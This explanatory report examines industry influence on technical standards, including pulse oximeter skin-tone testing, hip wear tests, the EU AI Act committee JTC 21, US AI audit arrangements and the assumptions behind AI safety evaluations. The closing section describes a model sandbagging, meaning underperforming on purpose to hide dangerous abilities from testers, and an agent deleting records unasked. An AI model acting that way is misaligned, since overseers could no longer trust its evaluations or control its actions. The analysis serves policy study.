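The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) recommends tests with at least 150 healthy volunteers and at least 3,000 paired measurements. Staff would sort the volunteers with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades, into light, medium and dark groups, each with at least a quarter of the total. They would also measure skin colour with an instrument, because people judge shades differently.

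The draft would still require Arms to be below 3, but it would also limit the difference in average error between any two groups to 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85 per cent and 3.5 points when it is between 70 and 85. If the two volunteers with 5-point errors in the invented example represent the dark group and all the errors are overestimates, the difference is 4 points. That exceeds both limits, so the oximeter that passed the old tests would fail the new one.

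ISO revised its own test at the same time. The third edition of its oximeter standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), replaced the 2017 edition in April. It requires more volunteers with a wider range of skin colours, lowers the Arms limit and makes manufacturers calculate the difference in results between skin tones. The two revisions still differ widely, as the results for the 34 oximeters show. The testers applied the new rules as ISO and the FDA had described them when the study began. The table gives the results for groups of 24 volunteers.

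| Rules | Minimum volunteers | Limit on difference between skin tones | Oximeters that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, 2017 | 10 | No | 28 of 34 |
| FDA, 2013 | 10 | No | 22 of 34 |
| ISO, as expected | 24 in the 2025 draft | Yes | 21 of 34 |
| FDA, as expected | 150 in the 2025 draft | Yes | 1 of 34 |

Only one oximeter passed under the FDA's rules, but the other 33 may have failed because too few people were tested, rather than because they work less well on dark skin. The FDA requires 95 per cent confidence that the difference is below the limit, which a small group can rarely provide. Suppose an oximeter's average error varies between people with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and skin colour has no effect. With six dark-skinned and six light-skinned volunteers, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 0.87. The 95 per cent confidence interval then extends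 about 1.7 points either side of the result, so even a measured difference of zero could not rule out a true difference of 1.5 points. With 38 people in each group, about a quarter of 150, the interval shrinks to about 0.7 points either side.

More of the 34 oximeters passed when the testers used larger groups. The testers also simulated different selections of volunteers and found that 18 models could pass or fail depending on who was in the group. A test with 24 people is therefore much better than one with ten at detecting a large difference, but a device may still pass or fail by luck.

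A larger test costs more, and researchers must lower the blood oxygen of more volunteers and draw blood from their arteries. In March 2025, organisations commenting on the draft asked the FDA to move closer to the upcoming ISO standard and to justify its larger sample (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders*). The FDA expected some oximeters already on sale to meet its criteria without major changes.

The draft is still not in force. In the FDA's plans for fiscal 2026, the oximeter guidance was only "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it has since moved up to the second tier of priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidance Development* explains that the agency publishes second-tier documents "as resources permit". The agency generally aims to finalise, withdraw or otherwise deal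 with 80 per cent of drafts within three years of the end of public comment, and all of them within five. For the oximeter draft, those periods end in 2028 and 2030.

Until then the 2013 guidance still applies, even though the Michigan findings are six years old. Even a final version would not by itself remove older oximeters from hospitals. Some manufacturers are acting before the FDA does. HospiMedica's *Reusable Pulse Oximetry Sensor Improves Accuracy Across Skin Tones* reports that Philips found, though only in its own tests, a difference of less than 0.5 points between dark and light skin for a new sensor at saturations of 85 per cent and above.

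### Who wrote the oximeter test

A joint ISO and IEC working group called "Oximeters" is responsible for the standard, according to DIN's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026). The new edition lists the parent committees, which cover breathing equipment and medical electrical devices, but not their members. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/FDIS 80601-2-61*.

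Manufacturers very probably took part. Philips says that it works with standards organisations on oximeter testing. But no public record shows who proposed testing on ten volunteers, whether anyone asked for a separate result for dark skin, or who objected if they did. There are no public documents comparable to the tobacco companies' memos or the emails about the NSA's constants.

The old test suited manufacturers, because it was cheap and did not require them to redesign oximeters that worked badly on dark skin. But this doesn't show that they shaped the test, so the causal condition of the three-part test of capture remains unproven. The FDA's 2013 guidance also suggests that the flaw could have arisen without industry steering. The agency knew enough about skin colour to ask for dark-skinned volunteers, yet it still combined everyone's errors into one number. The tests' designers may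 simply have wanted to know how accurate an oximeter was overall, and thought that ten volunteers were enough to find out.

ISO, where manufacturers could take part in the drafting, finished its revision before the FDA did. The ISO test is less demanding than the one in the FDA's draft, and manufacturers would save money if the FDA adopted it. How the FDA chooses its final sample size could therefore provide evidence of capture, though the agency could also have good reasons to reduce it.

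### Hips tested at a good angle

An artificial hip has a ball that moves inside a cup fixed to the pelvis. In the 2000s many surgeons used hips with a metal ball and a metal cup, hoping they would last longer in active patients than hips with a plastic cup. The metal surfaces wear slowly as long as a thin film of fluid separates them. If the ball presses on the cup's rim (edge loading), the film breaks down and the metal sheds particles of cobalt and chromium that can destroy the surrounding tissue.

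Laboratories test wear in a simulator that bends and loads an artificial hip millions of times to imitate walking. The main international method, ISO 14242-1 (first published in 2002), applies the load to the cup at 30 degrees from its central axis. This corresponds to a cup implanted at a tilt of about 45 degrees, a normal target for surgeons.

A half-sphere cup has its rim 90 degrees from the axis, which leaves 60 degrees of metal between the load and the rim. A shallower cup with its rim at 75 degrees leaves 45 degrees. If the surgeon implants that shallower cup 15 degrees too steeply, only 30 degrees remain. The standard test includes neither the steeper tilt nor the small separation of ball and cup that can occur as a patient walks.

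Imperfect placement is common. Surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital reported in 2011 that, of 1,823 cups, only 63 per cent were within the target range for tilt, and 50 per cent were within the target ranges for both tilt and how far forward the cup faced.

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold a metal hip, the ASR, with a cup shallower than a half-sphere. One version, the ASR XL, replaced the whole joint, while the resurfacing version put a metal cap on the patient's own bone. The FDA cleared the ASR XL through 510(k) in 2005 without requiring a clinical trial. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg later traced its predicates back more than five decades, through 95 devices. Some of the early ones had been abandoned because too many failed.

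In August 2010 DePuy recalled both versions, which about 93,000 people had received worldwide. According to the joint registry for England and Wales, about 12 per cent of patients with the resurfacing version and 13 per cent of those with the ASR XL had needed another operation within five years. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that an internal company analysis from 2011 had put the expected five-year failure rate at nearly 40 per cent.

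The history of the two versions in the United States supports the Institute of Medicine's criticism. The resurfacing version used the same cup but had to go through premarket approval, a stricter route that requires clinical evidence. In 2009 the FDA refused to approve it on the evidence DePuy submitted. DePuy continued to sell the ASR XL, which had needed no such evidence. In 2016 the FDA stopped allowing metal-on-metal total hips through 510(k) and required premarket approval for them too.

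ISO published a test method for edge loading, ISO 14242-4, in 2018, eight years after the recall. The laboratory sets the cup at a steeper angle and misaligns the centres of the ball and cup, so that the ball slides towards the rim and loads it during each simulated step. By 2018, surgeons had largely stopped using metal-on-metal total hips, but the method is still useful because ceramic and plastic cups can also be damaged at the rim.

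ISO's subcommittee on bone and joint replacements is responsible for both methods. ISO publishes the subcommittee's member countries but not the experts they send, so the public record does not show whether DePuy or its competitors were represented when the committee chose 30 degrees. Lawsuits over the ASR made many company papers public, but the best-known ones concern what DePuy knew about its own product and do not show the company asking ISO for an easier test.

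The angle also has a plausible innocent explanation. Most artificial hips in 2002 had plastic cups, which wear at much the same rate over a range of tilts, and a single standard position made it easier for laboratories to compare results. The committee probably chose a test that was reasonable for those hips, and manufacturers then applied it to a design that was much less tolerant of a badly placed cup.

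## Who writes the standards for AI evaluation

The public record does not show who proposed ten volunteers for the oximeter test or a 30-degree load for artificial hips. JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that drafts standards for the EU's AI Act, is similarly secretive. But it is still at work, and outsiders have tried to find out who belongs to it. The two available membership counts seem to contradict each other.

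### Two counts of one committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer a request for one. Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates corporate lobbying, therefore compiled its own list of 143 people for *Bias baked in*. It searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee or whom others described as members, and added a few names from conference profiles and similar pages.

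| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent of the list, and Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on it. A critic quoted by Euronews (2025) called it "deeply problematic" that the Commission had delegated AI policymaking to a private body.

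The second count comes from a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness task group, led by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), sent out in March 2025. It asked about members' nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. CEN and CENELEC keep the results on an internal platform, so the public cannot see the exact shares or how many people replied.

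Both counts could be accurate, because much depends on how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with companies, but a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire may well tick "independent". If all 24 consultants on the Observatory's list did so, companies would account for 38 per cent of the same 143 people and everyone else for 62 per cent. Neither label is obviously right, since consultants on the committee do not have to say who pays them.

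The Observatory's list was also incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the Observatory missed 57, and the true share of companies and consultancies could be from 39 per cent (if none of the 57 came from business) to 68 per cent (if all did). People who sell AI services probably have more reason than civil servants to mention the committee on LinkedIn, which would inflate the business share in the Observatory's list, though the Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias. The questionnaire could be biased the other way if people who care about inclusiveness were more likely to answer it.

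The Commission has described the membership both ways. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it accepted that industry was still in the majority and defended this by saying that technical standards need industry's knowledge. Thirteen months later, it cited the questionnaire to the Ombudsman. Business probably supplies about half the experts, give or take ten percentage points, and nobody outside the committee can be more precise.

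### Where the decisions are made

A head count is a poor measure of influence, because most members do not write anything and national delegations vote rather than individual experts. Each delegation takes its position from a committee at home. Some of these committees publish their membership. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on the French committee and 30 of 52 on the Dutch one. On the British committee, two of 89 members came from civil society.

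A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert told the Observatory of a meeting at which people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions, and all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present their national committee's agreed position, but they can choose what to stress and when to ask a question. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write the standards.

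Much of this comes from anonymous interviews that nobody else can check, and other facts count against it. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to the first AI Act standard from the beginning.

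So large companies are in a strong position on JTC 21, as they were at 3GPP and on the tobacco committee. To show capture, one would have to find a text that they skewed in their own favor. The best candidate is an international standard that some of them wanted Europe to adopt.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the meaning of risk

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. ISO and IEC already had a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. An expert who worked on both the international committee and the European one, JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for Article 17. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for the Article 17 work.

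The Commission rejected the standard for this purpose, mainly because of its definition of risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

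Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and discovers that the software wrongly rejects many disabled candidates. A repair would cost €2 million, and the company expects to lose €500,000 in compensation and sales if it does nothing. If risk means danger to the company's objectives, leaving the fault alone can look like good management. Under the Act, the company has to start from the harm to the applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their systems affect individuals and society, but it leaves them a good deal of freedom in deciding how to respond to what they find.

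Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, gave a second reason: the international standard deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted European law and replacing the rest. This produced a separate European standard, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as part of a wider suite and not specific to any sector. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a product page from the British standards body, offers companies that already use the international standard a mapping between their existing system and their duties under the Act.

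If the expert's account is right, this was a failed attempt to steer a standard. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have served companies that had already built their procedures around it, and would have departed from the purpose of the law. Other committee members resisted, the Commission was prepared to reject it, and Europe did not adopt the text, so this was not capture.

Industry may have more influence one step earlier, at ISO and IEC. Over a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Company employees edited six of the seven international texts with a listed editor. Consumer and labour groups with a seat on JTC 21 do not automatically get one at ISO and IEC, and they would need twice the staff to take part in both. This resembles Philip Morris's plan to do the technical work in CORESTA and have ISO endorse it, except that the Commission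 now checks the result against the law.

### Missed deadlines and a first citation

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management for more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The rest of the programme also ran late. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original April 2025 deadline for the standards and then its August 2025 deadline, according to European Parliament Research. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. These allowed small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts, and allowed drafts that did well in the public enquiry to skip the separate formal vote. The measures save months, but they also leave the drafting to fewer people and remove a stage at which opponents could object.

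*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved the law's deadlines, partly because the standards were missing.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

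Companies that sell high-risk systems have therefore gained 12 to 16 months without these duties. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large firms had deliberately delayed the work to keep it at ISO. There is little evidence for this. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, so the committee began without a final law. A dozen officials who reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 found faults in the level of detail and in how the standards fitted together, which are common in difficult drafting. Delay also hurts smaller companies, which are least able to work out what the law requires without a standard.

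As of October 2026, EN 18286 was the only one of these standards the Commission had cited. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October. The standards for how to measure an AI system and what counts as a pass were still in development.

For general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, the Commission had not requested standards. Instead, it points developers to a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the groups that wrote the code, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had expressed interest in taking part. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that only the model developers were invited to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Still, the people who drafted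 the code did not work for the companies, unlike the drafters on most standards committees. However, following the code does not give developers the presumption of conformity.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory also formally asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that Small Business Standards leads. The Commission answered in August that it held no documents showing affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. Some of its officials can log in to the committee's platform, but the platform shows only the national body that appointed each expert.

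CEN and CENELEC's rules partly explain this. Their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal the identity or affiliation of others when using information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes. Many settings have similar rules to let people speak freely, but one non-profit participant told the Observatory that these are so broad that members cannot discuss who is on the committee. When the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025, it noted that the Commission had also cited "personal data protection and copyright" as reasons for withholding the minutes.

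The Observatory argued that the secrecy was no longer lawful. It reasoned that if a harmonised standard is part of EU law, as the Court of Justice held in the case about Irish stone, the public should be able to see who writes it and what the writers say. The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on whether an overriding public interest might also require disclosing minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho's staff then arranged to ask the Commission what legal means it had to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

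*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman, Anjinho, accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of finished standards was "meaningful" and substantive, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so.

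The finding concerns the Commission's conduct and does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced. An Ombudsman's suggestions are also not binding. The legal question about minutes and membership will stay open until a court or legislators settle it. Legislators could do so in the standardisation regulation that the Commission proposed in October 2026.

### The United States and the White House Accord

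American agencies influence AI evaluation mainly through guidance that companies may ignore. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it industry's main government contact for AI testing. Its staff write draft guidance, publish it for comment and revise it.

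In 2025 NIST also began writing "zero drafts", early texts on subjects including AI testing that it gives to private standards committees to develop. This addresses a problem that Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties described to Corporate Europe Observatory. Drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy can submit it. With a zero draft, the public agency writes the first text, although the committee can later change any of it.

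Industry has some influence over NIST and CAISI. CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers, so it depends on the goodwill of a few companies and has some reason not to offend them. Both bodies also need enough experts of their own, as the Dual_EC_DRBG affair showed.

A newer arrangement bypasses the standards bodies. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that uses the administration's name for all AI. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

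The companies therefore hire their own auditors a month before the standards are due. The White House announced the dates on 3 December, 59 days before the standards are due, while ISO takes about three years to produce a standard. Hardly anyone could write standards from scratch and consult the public on them in 59 days. Whoever formally writes them, the minimum standards will probably draw heavily on existing documents, and the six companies have the most detailed ones. If the companies write the standards themselves, six competitors will be agreeing on how closely to supervise their own work. They might still agree on something demanding, since each would suffer if another caused a disaster, but none of them gains from a rule that its own controls fail.

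### Auditors as authors

Companies that sell audits have a financial interest in these standards. An audit firm that comments on a draft may know better than anyone which checks are practical, but it also earns more if the standard requires frequent audits or a method it already sells, and less if the standard lets a public body do the work. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on JTC 21. Ernst & Young had also assessed earlier draft standards for the Commission. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about a possible conflict of interest, the Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI standards. The Commission's own staff now assess them.

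American accounting went through a similar change. Until 2003 the accountants' professional association wrote the standards for auditing listed companies. Congress gave the task to a new oversight board after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from it.

An auditor's interest in pleasing the client is more worrying than an interest in more auditing, and there is good experimental evidence on it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories in Gujarat, India, that were required to have annual pollution audits. Normally, each factory chose and paid its auditor. For a randomly selected half of the factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned the auditor at random and paid from a central fund. They also had engineers repeat some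 of the measurements, and later paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Under the new one, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the random assignment achieved by itself. Unlike smoke, an AI company's system of internal controls has no single correct reading that a second team could check. This makes an AI auditor's leniency harder to detect, so it matters more who hires the auditor.

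### Consortia, and a short way to ISO

Industry groups also write evaluations outside standards bodies. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium best known for benchmarks of computing speed, released a safety benchmark for chatbots called AILuminate in December 2024. Its members include companies whose systems the benchmark grades, as well as academic researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, which four AI developers founded in 2023, has only companies as members and publishes their shared view of good practice in areas such as safety testing.

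Consortia work faster than ISO and can bring together people who have run the tests. Their members want customers and governments to trust the results, so they have a reason to avoid a test that is obviously too easy. But consortia have no duty to hear consumers or workers, and no national delegation can block a text. A later committee may still start from a consortium's method by default, because by then laboratories know how to run it and have results to compare.

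The joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology can approve an outside organisation to submit finished specifications, which skip the usual drafting stages and go to a vote of the national bodies. In 2021, a Linux Foundation project's format for listing software components became an international standard this way. If a safety benchmark took the same route, national bodies could comment on it and vote it down, but they would have had no part in choosing its threat model, including the attackers and harms it tests for.

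The slower route is to bring a method into ISO/IEC 42119, the ISO and IEC series on testing AI, where working groups can examine it in detail. With either route, a benchmark may need secret test material, which a smoking machine does not. MLCommons keeps half of AILuminate's 24,000 prompts secret so that developers cannot train their chatbots on them. A published standard could describe how to choose and score the prompts, but printing the secret ones would spoil the test. Somebody would have to keep and renew the secret list, and if the consortium did this, it would still control much of the test after ISO had adopted the method.

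### Opening the membership lists

The simplest remedy is to disclose who drafts the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to name its experts' affiliations, release its minutes and make consultants disclose their clients. The Commission objects that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need study, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests. The commercial objection has some force for drafts, which are close to the product the standards bodies sell, but little for a list of names, which they don't sell.

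Experience elsewhere also suggests the risk is small. 3GPP and the IETF publish attendance and still produce standards that the whole telecoms industry uses. The French, British and Dutch committees on AI publish their members too. A better objection is that disclosure changes nothing by itself, though it did make Baron and Kanevskaia's study of chairs possible and would settle the argument over the two counts of JTC 21. Disclosing consultants' clients would be harder, since clients often insist on confidentiality and a consultant could leave the committee instead of naming them.

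### Quotas and conflicts of interest

A stronger measure would limit how many places any one interest can hold. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits private standards bodies in the United States, has long used the rule of thumb that no single interest should make up more than a third of a safety committee or a majority of any other committee. On Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, JTC 21 would fail the safety committee rule even if the consultants were left out.

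The result of a quota depends on how people are classified, as the two counts of JTC 21 have shown. A bank that both buys and builds AI systems could count as a user or a producer. There may also be too few qualified people outside industry to fill the other seats, in which case the committee would have to leave them unfilled or wait. A cap on each corporate group, like 3GPP's cap on votes, would be easier to apply. It would directly address the case of the seven delegates who shared a line manager, provided the committee knew whom they worked for.

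The Observatory went further and proposed adopting the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge. The Commission is probably right about that, but a rule that only required members to disclose their interests would retain that knowledge.

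### Paying consumer and labour groups

The EU already funds four organisations to represent interests that would otherwise be weak in standardisation. They can speak and comment but have no vote. The Commission gave the Ombudsman these average yearly grants, which cover all their work on standards and not only AI:

| Organisation | Interest | Average yearly grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
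| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The funding totals about €4.2 million. According to the Commission, it covers most of these groups' costs and has grown since 2015. But if one full-time expert costs €120,000 a year, including travel, ETUC's grant would pay for only three to follow every European standard that matters to workers. ECOS seems only to monitor the AI work.

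Funding has helped these groups take part. Small Business Standards leads a working group, and it started the inclusiveness task group with ETUC. But funding does not give them votes in the national delegations. The Commission's evaluation found that they still struggle with the length of the process, the way the standards bodies are run and a shortage of skills. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents. More funding would help most if some of it went to groups inside the national committees, which hold the votes. A group that depends on Commission grants may hesitate to criticise the Commission, although ETUC, which receives one, has openly criticised leaving fundamental rights to private bodies.

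ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the High-Level Forum on standardisation, where various interests advise on priorities, received a three-year extension in September 2025. The forum can influence which standards Europe asks for, but it has no part in writing the tests.

### Letting the Commission write the text

Under the AI Act, the Commission may write common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. Under the Act as passed in 2024, it may do so if it does not expect to cite a harmonised standard within a reasonable time and, for instance, the standards bodies have missed a deadline or done too little to protect fundamental rights. It must repeal the specifications once it cites a harmonised standard on the same subject.

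By the time the Commission answered the Ombudsman in February 2026, CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines. The Commission was still not planning common specifications, preferring to support JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

If the Commission drafted the standards, elected legislators could hold it to account and anyone could request its documents. A committee that is half industry would also no longer decide how much bias is acceptable. But the Commission has few technical staff compared with the companies, and it would have to consult the same experts. Pressure has also influenced public drafting, as with the generous multipliers for diesel emissions. A company that wants a weak test would lobby officials instead of a standards committee, though it might have to do so more openly.

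The European consumer organisation BEUC proposes less drastic changes in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024). The Commission could require a standard to be drafted exclusively in the European bodies, which would stop a committee from importing an ISO text. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks proposals before publication, would also assess whether a new law delegates lawmaking to standards bodies. These changes would lead to further divergence from international standards, making it more expensive to sell the same product in several markets. The divergence would also be in tension with World Trade Organization rules that favour international standards.

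### Public testers and licensed regulators

Governments could also employ people full time to write and run evaluations. Britain did so in 2023 with its Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. A permanent taskforce could bring tested methods to a standards committee, as Fort suggested for AI safety institutes generally. Its staff would know from their own work which attacks succeed, so they would not have to rely on companies' claims.

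A government testing body would need access to the companies' models, which in Britain and the United States has depended largely on the companies' agreement. It would have to compete with the same companies for staff, and some of its testers would expect to work for them later. A security agency that worries mainly about terrorists and foreign states could also neglect to test for discrimination or harm to a chatbot's own users.

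Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more radical change in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete, which should give them a reason to invent better and cheaper tests. A regulator could change a test as soon as it found a better one, without waiting for a committee to reach consensus.

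But a company would choose its regulator, as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, and would be tempted to pick a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with the top rating later failed. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would monitor results and withdraw the licence of a regulator that missed its targets. That can work for frequent harms, because the government would soon have enough data to identify a regulator whose clients cause too many accidents. It works badly for a rare disaster, because a lax regulator and a strict one may have identical records until the disaster happens.

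## What AI safety evaluations assume about the threat

Regulators cannot wait for a rare AI disaster to learn which systems are dangerous, so they and AI companies rely on tests. A test mostly finds the kinds of harm its designers thought to look for. Three documents now in use, from the EU, China and an industry consortium, name such different harms that a company could satisfy one without testing for the main harms in another.

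### The parts of an AI threat model

The designers of a safety test have to decide who or what might cause harm. A malicious user may want help with a crime, while a careless one may follow bad medical advice. An AI system can also do damage nobody asked for, such as when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating software) deletes a company's records while tidying its files. A test made up of forbidden requests mainly covers malicious users.

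Designers also have to assume how much skill and access an attacker has. The most powerful kind of access is to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the provider's filters and retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama 3 model and tested whether the model would comply with such requests. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) points out that these tests did not allow for users removing the safeguards, which can be done cheaply by retraining. The results therefore applied only to people who used the model unmodified.

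Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. A model that fails a task when asked only once may succeed with more computing time, software tools, better instructions or extra training. A test with little elicitation therefore assumes an attacker who makes equally little effort.

Most tests cover one copy of one model, although companies now run many copies together. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported on many AI agents acting together, a threat that these tests leave out.

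Finally, designers choose which harms to count and where to set the pass mark. In a test of behaviour, such as the hypothetical poison benchmark, a chatbot passes by refusing. In a test of ability, testers ask a model to do part of a dangerous task, often with its safeguards removed, and the result is reassuring if the model fails. Carmakers had to do something to get a good emissions result, even if they only taped over the seams in the bodywork. But an AI company can get a reassuring result on an ability test by putting less effort into eliciting the model's abilities.

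### From failed tasks to a safe model

Testers cannot let a model help with a real attack, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer but need similar abilities. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how AI companies use these tasks to decide whether to release a model. The company lists the ways its model could cause harm, designs proxy tasks for them and tries to get the model to do the tasks. If the model fails, the company concludes that the model probably lacks dangerous abilities and is safe to deploy.

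Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. If the model can cause serious harm, it can do so by one of the routes the testers considered.
2. A model that can cause harm by one of those routes can also do the proxy tasks for it.
3. If the model can do the proxy tasks, the testers' elicitation would have shown it.
4. The model failed the proxy tasks.

If all four are true, the model cannot cause serious harm. But the test only establishes the fourth.

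Premise 1 fails if the testers overlook a route. When the danger is a malicious user, they need to find every route the user could find. This is difficult if the user is a government, but may be possible with enough expert help. When the danger is the model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart consider the premise much harder to justify, because a model may notice routes that humans do not.

Premise 2 fails if a model can cause the harm without being able to do the proxy task. Suppose testers check whether a model can write a program that breaks into a bank's network. A model that fails may still be able to write an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. Security experts are familiar with the shortcuts human attackers take, but a model might use a method that no human would.

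Premise 3 is easier to defend when the threat is misuse than when it is a model acting on its own. Testers can work with a version that has no safety training and retrain it, while the public gets only a monitored version, so testers should get more out of the model than an attacker could. They lose much of this advantage if the company publishes the weights. A model acting on its own might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging), and testers can't use a human attacker's skill as a yardstick, so they would have to find the true limit of the model's abilities.

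No safety test proves its assumptions, but a model's failure at a proxy task is still evidence that it is safe. The strength of that evidence depends largely on elicitation. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would succeed at the proxy tasks 80 per cent of the time and a harmless one 10 per cent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 5 per cent. If weak elicitation means that a dangerous model succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, the chance after a failure is about 14 per cent. If a dangerous model always hides its abilities, the failure gives no reassurance.

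Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations are useful even when nobody can justify the assumptions behind them. They want regulators to make companies publish and defend these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing them, and to stop the development of high-risk systems if the defence is inadequate. Publishing the assumptions would take little effort, but the rule on stopping is far more demanding, because by their own account nobody can currently justify many of them. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, and they may well regard a halt as the right result.

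A test that has to work for future models needs further assumptions. Companies look for precursors, lesser abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors come first and the gap is long enough for testers to notice them. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet show that either condition holds. These assumptions matter for standards because a committee that takes three years to publish a test is choosing tasks for models that do not exist yet.

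### The EU code and its four named risks

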